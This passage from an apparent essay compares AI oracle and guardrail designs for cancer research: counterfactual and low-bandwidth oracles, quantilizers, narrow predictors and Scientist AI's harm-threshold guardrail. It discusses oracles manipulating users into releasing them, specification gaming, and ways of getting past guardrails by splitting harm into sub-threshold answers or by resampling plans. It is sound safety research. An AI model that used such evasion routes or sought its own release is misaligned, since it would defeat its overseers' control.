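which asks how likely y would be if the system announced q. In the funding example, the right answer is 0.6 if q is 0.6, and 0.05 if q is 0.3. Each question has one right answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose between. To help it learn, they suggest that developers set up toy situations in which announcements affect outcomes and include the results in the training data. No training signal may flow back through the released number into the predictor, in keeping with consequence invariance.

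The choice arises only when the scaffold decides what to release. It looks for a number that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

so that the predictor would still stand by the number once everyone had reacted to it. For example, a price forecast should match the price that traders will arrive at after seeing the forecast. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold picks one by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as preferring the safer answer.

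Sometimes no announced chance of success matches the true chance that results from announcing it. Suppose a charity supports only neglected research, and will fund the programme only if its announced chance is below 50%. The programme has a 60% chance with the charity's money and 20% without it, so announcing a number below 50% makes the true chance 60%, and announcing 50% or more makes it 20%. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then release the number closest to being consistent. Here that is just under 50%, about ten percentage points below the true chance.

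That release is hard to call honest unless it comes with a note, because the predictor's own estimate of what will happen is 60%. The design also allows the scaffold to decline to answer, but the charity would then have to decide without a forecast, and that decision also affects the programme.

When several answers are consistent, the audited rule at least lets people read how the system chooses among them. But truth alone no longer determines the output. Code that picks an answer for its effects is selecting an output to bring about an outcome, so the whole system is slightly agentic by the definition used here. It chooses from a very short list of answers, each of which would come true if given.

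Somebody also has to define "safer". If laboratories build research agents whenever they expect their rivals to, forecasts of 80% and 10% for such a race might both be consistent, and 10% would be the sensible choice under a rule meant to prevent AI accidents. The funding example is harder. If the programme intends to build an agent, 0.05 is the safer forecast under a rule that counts only AI accidents, because an unfunded programme builds nothing. Under a rule that also counts deaths from cancer, the safer forecast might be 0.6. Whoever writes the rule may therefore decide whether the programme is funded, years in advance and without having heard of it.

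One choice of this kind may not matter much, but a widely used system would make many. Twenty unrelated forecasts with two consistent answers each allow 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations of honest announcements. A rule that always favored the same kind of outcome could greatly change events even if every forecast were accurate. Choosing at random would remove that bias, but it would sometimes pick the more harmful answer.

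For the cancer programme, the system could more simply tell the funders that the chance of success is 60% if they pay and 5% if they don't. Neither number depends on what the system announces, and the decision goes back to the funders. In the stock market, no single reader can decide whether most people buy or sell. Even if the system gave a forecast for each case, each trader would still have to guess what the others would do.

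## Designs that limit which answers can come out

Several researchers have designed AIs with limits on which answers they can give, or which answers earn them a reward, instead of training them to have no goals. Such limits can keep an answer from influencing events. For example, a forecast can't move a market if no trader sees it. Four of these designs give very different replies to "How can cancer be cured?", and only one returns a complete plan.

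### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make much more pessimistic assumptions than Bengio and colleagues. They treat the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that collects rewards, and they suppose that it could write at least one answer that would lead its users to set it free. Their counterfactual oracle has to be safe even under these assumptions.

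Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system stores the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The authors call this an erasure. The other 99 times, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity the oracle must estimate, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a scoring rule that favours honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². Only erasures count towards the expected reward, so the oracle's best answer is o = E(F | E), the average value of F when nobody sees the answer and o therefore can't influence F. An answer that tricks people into freeing the oracle earns nothing, because people see only the answers that carry no reward.

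To show the effect, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made its ordinary profit. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the predicted one, so a company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. To be right in public about that company, it would have had to predict 10.5, which would have raised the profit to match. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy on public predictions to remove the incentive to influence outcomes.

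Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, thinks that forecasting as if the answer will stay hidden gives up too much, because the forecast is then wrong about the world of anyone who reads it. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen so that whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability is in the set. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. Suppose the cancer programme has a 60% chance of success with funding and 5% without. If funders would withhold their money when they hear no forecast, the smallest set contains only 5%, and the programme ends. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast reports both 5% and 60%, which seems much more useful to the funders.

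The counterfactual oracle suits questions that somebody can settle later without having seen the oracle's answer. "What share of patients diagnosed with pancreatic cancer in 2030 will be alive in 2035?" works well because a cancer registry will eventually hold the result. "Will this treatment work?" is harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the answer is useful only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. A laboratory that asks about 500 treatments, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, should expect to run about five tests without the oracle's advice, which seems acceptable.

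The scoring system can't judge a plan by its results after an erasure, because nobody reads the plan or follows it. If the system checked whether cancer had been cured, a brilliant plan and a page of nonsense would get the same score. A robot could carry out the hidden plan to produce a result, but then the oracle would be rewarded for its effects on the world, which the design was meant to prevent.

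A user could get around this by asking the oracle to predict a document, such as the treatment guidelines that a cancer institute will publish in 2035. The system can compare the prediction with the real guidelines once they are published. But the oracle would be predicting what others will write without its help, so at best the user gets the guidelines some years early. There is also a risk that an AI might have written the guidelines.

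Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, offers a version that never hides a real answer. The oracle works with a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in that model, then displays it in the real world. A plan still can't earn a score for curing anyone, because nobody in the model reads it. The oracle has a harder time learning, though, because its records contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people got answers to unrelated questions, which gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would.

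Both versions can fail if people who get no answer ask another oracle. Suppose a hospital consults the health ministry's oracle whenever its own is silent. The hospital's oracle then predicts a world in which people have read the ministry's forecast, and that forecast may cause the events being predicted. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Holtman's version needs a similar rule for the imagined people in front of the blank screen, who will do whatever real people usually do. Such a rule would be hard to enforce in a laboratory where everyone can ask several AI systems.

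### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick an answer from a fixed list. If the list has 1,024 candidate compounds, the choice conveys 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), barely more than one typed character. That is too little for the oracle to argue for its own release, and it can't describe an agent that isn't on the list.

A ten-bit answer can still be very useful. Suppose one compound on the list works and a laboratory can test 50 a year. Finding it by testing in random order would take about ten years on average, but a good oracle could name it on the first day.

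People read this oracle's answer and act on it before anyone scores it, so it can be rewarded for advice that somebody followed. Some advice takes extra work to score. If the oracle picks one of many research projects and a funder backs it, nobody knows how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. A laboratory could compare compounds the same way.

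This reward depends on the answer's effects in the world, a dependence that consequence invariance rules out for Scientist AI. Safety has to come instead from the list of allowed answers and from settling each reward before the next question. If one reward covered many questions, the oracle could give a series of answers that were each safe but added up to a dangerous message.

The list also limits what the oracle can contribute, since the oracle can't suggest a compound that works if none on the list does. If the entries are research plans and one of them is to build an autonomous agent, an oracle rewarded for success may well choose it. To prevent this, someone has to notice that entry and remove it, and the oracle then can't put it back.

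A person who has written every entry on the list can easily cross out the dangerous ones. A chemist might prefer to have software generate a billion compounds. The oracle would still need only 30 bits to pick one, but nobody would have read the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that no entry could lead to the oracle's escape, but this doesn't exclude a compound that shrinks tumours within a year and damages the heart ten years later. If the laboratory scores the oracle after one year, choosing that compound could earn the highest score.

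### Knowing only one science

A protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and returns its three-dimensional shape. It cannot accept the question "How can cancer be cured?", and no set of atomic coordinates amounts to advice to build an agent. This design gives nearly complete protection against the danger in the cancer argument.

An AI whose answers are limited in this way can help with only one part of curing cancer. Knowing the shape of a tumour protein can help chemists look for a molecule that fits it, but somebody still has to work out whether blocking the protein would help patients, what else the molecule would do in the body, and how to run the trial.

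Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that most research stays within one field, so narrow systems may be enough for now, or could at least assist human researchers. For problems that need broader thinking, they proposed distillation, in which a large, general Scientist AI would produce examples and answers about, say, tumour chemistry, and a smaller network would learn from them. The smaller network would have some of the general system's ability to handle new cases, but would know only the relevant sciences.

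Distilling a general system into a narrow one keeps the most capable system away from most users. But somebody has to build the general system first, and whoever runs it can still ask it how to cure cancer. The narrow system will also learn the general system's mistakes, including any answers about certain molecules that a hidden preference has skewed.

"Only the relevant sciences" is also hard to define for cancer. A system that answers in words must learn from text about cancer research, and much of that text now discusses AI, which would take careful filtering to remove. A system that returns only shapes or binding strengths doesn't need this filtering, because its output cannot contain an agent. Restricting the output format seems more dependable than filtering the text, though it also limits the system to questions with numerical answers.

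A system with either limit could still cause harm. A program that designs medicines can also design poisons. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AIs which act in their own fields could collude.

### Sampling from the better human plans

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, is the only one of the four designs that returns a complete plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a score. For cancer, it would work like this:

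1. Take the plans that people might write, each with the probability that they would write it.
2. Rank the plans by their estimated chance of a cure.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by probability. If q is 0.01, this is the top 1%.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

Let D(a) be the probability that people would write plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The plans that survive step 3 had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. The other plans get zero. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this is never more than its share. For every plan, then,

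Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Adding this up over all the catastrophic plans gives

Pr(the quantilizer returns a catastrophic plan) ≤ Pr(people would write one) / q.

If one human plan in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. It is that high only if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%. A system that always returns the top-ranked plan has no such limit, because if that plan is catastrophic, the system will return it every time.

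MIRI also uses cancer as an example, noting that a system told only to reduce it might do so by giving people some other fatal illness first. People would hardly ever propose that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to return it, however well it scores. By the same reasoning, MIRI argues, a quantilizer will rarely propose handing the job over to a maximiser if that is a bizarre suggestion.

Building an agent counts as bizarre only if people rarely do it. In the three-route example, people try the agent 10% of the time, and it has the highest chance of a cure. With q at 0.1, the agent fills the top tenth, so the quantilizer recommends it every time. With q at 0.5, it recommends the agent 20% of the time. If people would build the agent in only one world in a thousand, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would recommend it 1% of the time. The design therefore protects against agents much better when few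 people think of building them, which is becoming less true of medical research.

The bound also depends on the share of plans that are catastrophic, which nobody knows. To show that this share is at most one in a million, reviewers would have to read millions of plans and recognise the bad ones. If they read 3,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident only that the true share was below about one in a thousand. With q at 0.01, that gives a bound of 10%.

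### When ordinary plans never cure cancer

The inequality that limits a quantilizer's chance of choosing a catastrophic plan also limits its chance of choosing one that cures cancer. That chance is at most the share of human plans that would work, divided by q. If one human plan in a billion would cure cancer, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 finds such a plan at most one time in ten million. If no person would ever write a plan that works, the quantilizer will never find one.

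Lowering q helps only if good plans are more common than catastrophic ones. Let G be the share of human plans that work and B the share that are catastrophic. For the quantilizer to return a working plan with probability s, q must be at most G / s, so the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is at least s × B / G. Suppose B is one in a million and the user wants an even chance of a cure. If one plan in a thousand works, the bound can be as low as 1 in 2,000. If one plan in a billion works, the bound is at least 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

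In the second case the top 1% consists almost entirely of plans that fail, and a plan may rank there because the scoring overrates it. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* says the method makes sense when it is enough to outperform people by a small factor. That could be true of improving a screening programme, but not of finding a cure that has eluded everyone.

The post also requires that a plan not be much better than its score suggests, although it may be much worse. If a plan were much better, the quantilizer could lose a large benefit that the score leaves out. Medical research sometimes produces important discoveries that nobody was looking for, and ranking projects by their chance of curing cancer could filter out the ones most likely to produce them. In that case, the guarantee about overall results no longer holds, though the bound on catastrophic plans still does.

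Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and video games in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than a system trained to maximise the given score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human play only in a task with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of human play. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair on this evidence.

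### One question put to all four

The three-route example shows how much each restriction reduces the chance of a cure. The last column gives that chance if people do what the system recommends.

| Design | What comes out | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | A forecast that people will most likely continue existing trials | No recommendation |
| Low-bandwidth oracle, all three routes listed | The autonomous agent | 0.50 |
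| Low-bandwidth oracle, agent crossed out | The human-led programme | 0.10 |
| Protein-structure predictor | Nothing, since no route is a protein | No recommendation |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | The human-led programme 60% of the time, each of the others 20% | 0.17 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | The autonomous agent | 0.50 |

With these numbers, a design gets a high chance of a cure only by recommending the agent, which is five times as likely to work as any other plan. If the human-led programme had a 40% chance, ruling out the agent would reduce the chance of a cure very little. The restrictions reduce it a lot when the dangerous plan is far better than the safe ones, which is also when people will be most tempted to loosen them.

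The low-bandwidth oracle and the quantilizer both work by limiting selection. Picking the best of 1,024 plans applies up to 10 bits of selection, and taking the top 1% applies about 6.6, since 2⁶·⁶ is about 100. A plan that people would write one time in a billion needs about 30 bits to become likely, so both designs hold back such a plan whether it is a cure or a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point about training that keeps an AI close to some familiar way of behaving. Such training limits both the risk and how valuable the AI can be, and the paper calls reducing the risk without losing the value an important open problem.

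### Splitting the problem into narrow questions

If one narrow answer isn't enough, a laboratory could ask many narrow questions without any system returning a plan to cure cancer. For example, it could choose a tumour protein, get its shape from a structure predictor, have a low-bandwidth oracle pick among 1,024 compounds, and ask a counterfactual oracle how many patients will drop out of the trial.

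Narrow systems could make a drug programme much more likely to succeed without anyone asking an AI for a plan. Suppose a programme succeeds only if the team picks the right protein, compound and dose. If unaided experts get each one right 20% of the time, they get all three right 0.8% of the time. If narrow systems raise the rate for each choice to 80%, the programme succeeds 51% of the time.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can also bring back the dangers that the limits removed. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers (10 bits) when people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. People could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke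 conclude that low-bandwidth oracles are best for problems that break into small questions whose answers people can verify one at a time.

Some questions in cancer research can be answered quickly. For example, a laboratory can find out within days whether a compound binds to a protein. But it may take years to learn whether blocking the protein helps patients live longer, and a team that waited for each such answer before asking the next question would lose much of the speed it wanted from AI.

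Splitting a plan into steps also causes problems for quantilizers, which MIRI says behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once from the top 1% of human plans (q = 0.01), a catastrophic plan becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was among human plans. If it chooses each step separately, the risk can multiply by 100 at every step. After three steps the factor can reach a million, so the upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe rises to 1.

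Even if every answer is safe, somebody has to decide what to ask. In the chain above, the laboratory's staff chose the protein, wrote the list of compounds and decided that a drug was worth pursuing. Their plan is only as good as their understanding of how the steps fit together. Suppose success also depends on a fourth choice, the general approach, which no narrow system helps with and which experts get right 20% of the time. The chance of success drops from 51% to about 10%. That is still 64 times the 0.16% they would manage without help, but most of the failures now come from the planning.

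Carey's post describes a similar limit in projects that would build a powerful system from many pieces of imitated human reasoning. Such a system might think much faster than people, but Carey doubts it could think better. Speed may be enough if a cure needs only a lot of competent work. But if it needs an idea that no human team would have, a human planner with excellent narrow tools may never ask the right question.

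An AI could choose the questions instead, but a program that keeps choosing narrow questions until it reaches a cure is an agent for the same reason as the cancer laboratory's five-step loop, even if every answer it receives is the shape of a protein. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design allows such a program, since the audited scaffold may supply any agency that creative thought requires. An auditor could read the code and learn the rule for choosing questions, but not necessarily what a thousand answers were leading to.

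## Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

Short lists and narrow questions limit what a system can say, so a health ministry that wants a complete plan for curing cancer has to let the system write one and then decide whether to use it. Scientist AI places its guardrail after the plan is written and before that decision, and the ministry should add its own reviewers.

### How the guardrail decides

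In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the guardrail in three steps. The system first lists plausible readings of a safety rule, because a phrase like "cause no serious harm" can mean many things. It then estimates the probability that an answer would break the rule under at least one of those readings. It rejects the answer if that probability is above a threshold.

The 2026 design adds a comparison with silence, so that the guardrail doesn't blame an answer for harm that would have happened anyway. Let H be the harmful event, q the answer, and c whatever the system knows about the situation, which may include earlier questions. The guardrail calculates

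Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)),

where logit stands for the log-odds. If Δ is greater than a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the draft answer is a plan for the ministry to build a research agent, and that such an agent would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The ministry has a 2% chance of building one if the system gives no answer and a 20% chance after reading the plan. Releasing the answer therefore raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so the answer is blocked.

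A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7. Because the scale measures proportional change, the threshold can block a tiny absolute increase in risk and allow a large one. An answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million adds 2.3 to the log odds and is blocked, while one that raises a risk from 20% to 40% adds 0.98 and passes. Designers would probably want a second limit, on the absolute increase.

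Comparing an answer with silence also makes the guardrail weaker against plans that call for agents that might be built anyway. If the ministry already had a 10% chance of building the agent, releasing the plan would raise the risk from 0.5% to 1%. That adds only 0.7, so the answer passes. The agent is as dangerous as before, but less of the danger is attributed to the plan. As agents become more common in medical research, the guardrail will become less likely to block plans that recommend them.

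The readings of "harm" can decide the outcome too:

| Reading of "harm" | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can no longer shut down an AI | 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 |
| An AI causes more than 1,000 deaths | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| Trial patients suffer injuries they never agreed to risk | 2% | 3% | 0.4 |

A guardrail that tests each reading separately blocks this plan. One that averages the probabilities across the three readings, treating them as equally likely, gets a rise of about 0.65 and lets the plan through, because the fairly common trial injuries outweigh the loss of control. The 2025 description suggests testing each reading separately. The 2026 design seems closer to averaging, since H is one event described in ordinary language and doubt about its meaning is part of its probability. Bengio and colleagues say that a hazardous reading should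 add to the estimated risk instead of disappearing, but it may not add much to an average.

People have to choose H, which the authors call a very difficult question and don't resolve. They say that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think H can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That seems fair for a user who asks once, but a user who generates 50 plans and keeps the best one that passes is applying optimisation pressure. If the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in 100, and its misses are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 dangerous plans gets through.

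### The reply to the cancer argument

In the cancer argument, an honest system may recommend an agent because the agent would work. The guardrail is to ask the same system what will happen if people build that agent. A predictor with enough information to give an agent a 50% chance of curing cancer should also be able to predict a good deal about how such agents go wrong. If it is honest, it will report that too, and the plan will never reach the ministry.

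This seems to be the strongest reply a defender of Scientist AI can make. The defender can grant that a plan that works may include an agent and that people may follow it. The reply depends only on a good estimate of the harm, not on a tired official noticing one bad step among 60 reasonable ones.

The risk of a plan like "Build an autonomous agent to run the research" may be hard to estimate well, because that sentence describes thousands of possible machines. Suppose nine in ten of the agents that laboratories would build from it carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the tenth carries a 40% risk. The average risk is about 4%, which is far from the risk of either kind of agent. The guardrail could return the plan with a request for details about how the laboratory would train the agent, what it could do, and who could switch it off. But the system may have recommended an agent because it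 couldn't work out the rest of the research itself, in which case it may not be able to predict what the agent will do either.

Checking also has a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can output any string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A detailed plan for an agent may include a program, and no algorithm can decide in general what a program will do when someone runs it. If a rule is about what such programs do, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

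This is less damaging to Scientist AI than it sounds, because its guardrail estimates probabilities and was never going to be perfect. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate for a guard in ordinary use, and perfect enforcement becomes possible in principle if outputs have a maximum length. Amer and colleagues conclude that anyone writing a rule about effects should state a tolerated error rate for a particular use and adversary, instead of demanding that something never happen.

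### When the data don't show the danger

The guardrail shares any honest mistakes the predictor makes, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to give accurate probabilities of harm.

A predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty offers some protection. If it gives 10% weight to a theory in which agents of this type escape half the time, that theory alone adds five percentage points to the estimated risk, and the guardrail will probably block the plan. An overconfident predictor is more worrying. Suppose laboratories have run 1,000 fairly weak research agents and none has escaped. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance that the next agent escapes at 1 in 1,002. That estimate is reasonable for another weak agent, but it could be far too low for a much more capable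 one if weakness kept the others from escaping.

The 2026 design requires every future event to work by a causal mechanism that has already operated, so that the predictor can learn about the mechanism from data. This assumption is natural in chemistry. It is much less clear that past data contain the mechanisms that matter for an agent more capable than any yet built. The more novel the plan, the more the estimate depends on the assumption.

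### Harm in instalments

A user could also obtain a dangerous plan piece by piece. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.5. A check with a threshold of 1 would pass all ten. If the increases add up, the total is 5, enough to raise a 0.1% risk to about 13%.

Giving the guardrail a list of earlier questions helps in some cases. If half the design for an agent is harmless and the other half completes it, a guardrail with a record of the first half should block the second. But the guardrail compares the risk of each answer with the risk of giving no answer at that point, when the earlier answers have already had their effect. In the example of ten answers, the next answer would still add only 0.5, even if the list showed that the risk had been climbing. The guardrail would also need a running total of the added risk, and even that can't cover pieces the user got from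 another company's AI. Amer and colleagues exclude from their analysis attacks that combine several permitted outputs.

The 2026 safety theorem handles this by assuming guardrail adequacy, meaning that the whole course of guarded use stays within the limit A_safe. Bengio and colleagues note that checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this, so it must be "checked or assumed" for each type of harm and each way of using the system. They suggest giving each answer a share of a fixed risk budget or keeping a running account of the risk. Either way, someone would have to show how the increases in risk from single answers combine. Bengio and colleagues leave rules for resetting or adjusting the account to future work.

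The shares would be very small. If A_safe is 0.69, enough to double the odds, and the system gives 1,000 answers, each can add at most 0.00069. The predictor would have to tell a risk of 1% from a risk of 1.0007%. With a million answers, the difference would be a thousand times smaller, and no forecaster of rare catastrophes is nearly that precise. Keeping a running total would avoid equal shares, since most questions about tumour biology add practically nothing, but a few reckless users could use up the budget and leave the system refusing a hospital's ordinary questions.

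### What a strict threshold blocks

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if the system stays silent. A plan to continue existing trials keeps the risk at 0.1%, a large human-led programme raises it to 0.15% because it also produces some dangerous knowledge, and the agent raises it to 1%. The rises in log-odds are 0, 0.4 and 2.3. A threshold of 3 allows all three plans, and a threshold of 1 blocks only the agent. A threshold of 0.3 also blocks the human-led programme, so the system can only recommend that the ministry continue its existing trials.

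*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes this trade-off using two error rates, the chance that a guardrail passes harmful content and the chance that it rejects benign or valuable content. According to the paper, the second error is particularly likely in sensitive fields, where legitimate discussion overlaps with harmful patterns. Cancer research is one of those fields, since much of it involves finding better ways to kill human cells.

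Withholding an answer is often unsafe for a patient with cancer, although the safety analysis treats silence as the safe option. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking an answer can withhold a warning or a remedy, and that nobody should presume this is harmless. Designers could include deaths from cancer in H, but cancer kills so many people that those deaths would dominate the estimate. A plan with a good chance of a cure would then lower the estimate, and the guardrail might approve the agent for that reason. Keeping a separate threshold for each harm seems better, although somebody still has to decide how many lives a given threshold is worth.

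### Questions the guardrail should refuse

The guardrail also checks the question. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that it reject any question with a contradictory premise, since such questions have no single correct answer. They proposed that it could also reject questions whose premises are possible but extremely improbable, especially where harm could result. Numerical errors can distort the answers to these questions, and when a user's demand conflicts with a safety rule, a very capable AI might find a convoluted interpretation that satisfies both. In doubtful cases, the system can pass the question to a person.

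For cancer, the effect of this rule depends on how the user asks. Sampling from plans that end in a cure assumes that the cure exists. If the user asks for a plan that makes every cancer curable by next Christmas, that assumption may have a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the guardrail would block the request. This is useful because the most extreme requests are the most likely to produce strange plans. The user could still ask how likely a particular plan is to meet the same deadline, because scoring a plan doesn't assume that it succeeds.

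The rule can also fail when a premise is merely detailed. Suppose a doctor describes a patient with 20 independent facts, each true of one patient in ten. The combination has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, far below any sensible cut-off, even though nothing about the patient is odd. A workable rule would have to be based on how surprising a premise is for its length, and Bengio and colleagues don't specify such a rule.

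### The DNA sequence

If the guardrail lets a plan through, people still have to decide whether to believe it. In the 2012 example, the oracle gives a DNA sequence that is said to cure cancer. The researchers thought people couldn't even verify for themselves that the sequence would fold into the protein the oracle described.

Part of that check is now much easier. Anyone with a table of the genetic code can translate the DNA into a chain of amino acids, and a structure predictor can estimate the chain's shape. But the shape alone doesn't establish what the protein will attach to. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an analysis of 74 structures of G-protein-coupled receptors, a family of proteins through which cells receive signals. The program AlphaFold 3 captured their overall architecture accurately but often put the molecules that bind to them in the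 wrong place. The article adds that even high-confidence predictions contain errors that the confidence scores don't reveal. A reader in 2026 can therefore check more of the oracle's claim than a reader in 2012 could, but still can't check the part about curing cancer.

A mathematical proof, by contrast, can be checked even if the oracle is dishonest. If the oracle writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can check that each line follows from the lines before it, which doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. This can be subtle, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

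No program can check a therapy this way, because the claim is about what happens in patients' bodies. Measuring five-year survival takes five years. Detecting rare harms also takes many patients. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such death. An oracle can suggest a faster experiment or a better early sign of success, but someone has to verify that suggestion too.

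In most plans for cancer research, a computer can check the dose arithmetic, the statistics and some of the software, but finding out whether the chosen protein matters in human tumours takes laboratory work. Testing whether a proposed research agent would stay under control is harder still, because a failed test could be the accident that the test was supposed to rule out.

### How well reviewers find errors

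Reviewers can read a proposal before anyone runs the experiment. The closest study of people reviewing AI-written plans, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), measured their opinions of quality, not how many errors they caught. Researchers collected four one-page proposals for each of eight projects, one by a human scientist and three by AI systems working from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers scored the 32 proposals without knowing who had written each one.

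The human panel preferred the human-written proposal in five of the eight projects, which is close to an even split, and rated the AI plans as comparable to the scientists' overall. This suggests that an AI-written plan will not look amateurish, so reviewers can't rely on poor quality as a warning. AI reviewers favored the AI-written proposals, scoring them about a point higher than the human ones. This bias matters for the short-term version of Scientist AI, which would use adapted language models as guardrails.

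A plan can look good and still fail when people try it. The 2026 survey *AI for Auto-Research* reports that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do when researchers carry them out.

Reviewers are much better at finding hidden flaws in research when they can see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Luo and colleagues looked for such flaws in research produced by two automated systems. The flaws included test data that had leaked into training and results picked after the fact. Audits that used only the finished manuscript were 53.7% accurate on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. With records of the workflow, accuracy rose to 81.5%. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains why in the case of AI reviewers, which cannot tell from the text alone that a reported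 experiment never took place.

These results concern finished research, which comes with data and code. A plan has no results yet, but the system that wrote it has a record of the alternatives it considered and the estimates it used. The ministry should ask for that record. Scientist AI can supply one more easily than most systems, because its Explainer can return the statements a prediction is based on along with the number.

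AI can help with reading a plan. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging many things that weren't errors. Missing omissions is a problem when checking a plan to build an agent, because the danger is in what the agent will do later, which the plan leaves out.

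AI reviewers also seem to favour proposals that look careful. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared pairs of machine-learning proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws and changed their answers when the proposals appeared in a different order. They favoured specific, conventional, step-by-step proposals even when those details contained the flaw, so a planner writing for such a reviewer would soon learn to add more steps.

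People and AI systems notice different problems, which is a good reason to use both. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers found a separate 26% of issues that no human reviewer had raised. They also repeated one another much more than the humans did, so a fourth AI reviewer may add less than a second person.

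However, help from an AI doesn't automatically make people better judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people assessed a language model's answers to questions in several fields. One study showed them opposing arguments, and the other gave them AI-written guidance for doing their own research. Neither method worked better than letting people question the model. Experts considered much of the guidance unhelpful, so better guidance might help more.

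Another approach is to divide a plan into claims that are easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some of these claims will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much we can learn from one experiment about a different system. A single misjudgement can invalidate the whole assessment. According to the paper, the method is still useful as long as each claim is easier to judge than the whole plan. For a cancer plan, it is clearly easier to judge whether a dose is within the range that patients have tolerated. But judging whether a drug is similar enough to the previous one for the earlier safety record to count may be as hard as judging the whole plan.

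### Carrying out a plan in stages

Since nobody can verify a whole cancer plan by reading it, the ministry could approve it one stage at a time:

1. Ask for the next stage only, with its purpose, its cost and the record of how the system arrived at it.
2. Write down what result would stop the project, before anyone sees the data.
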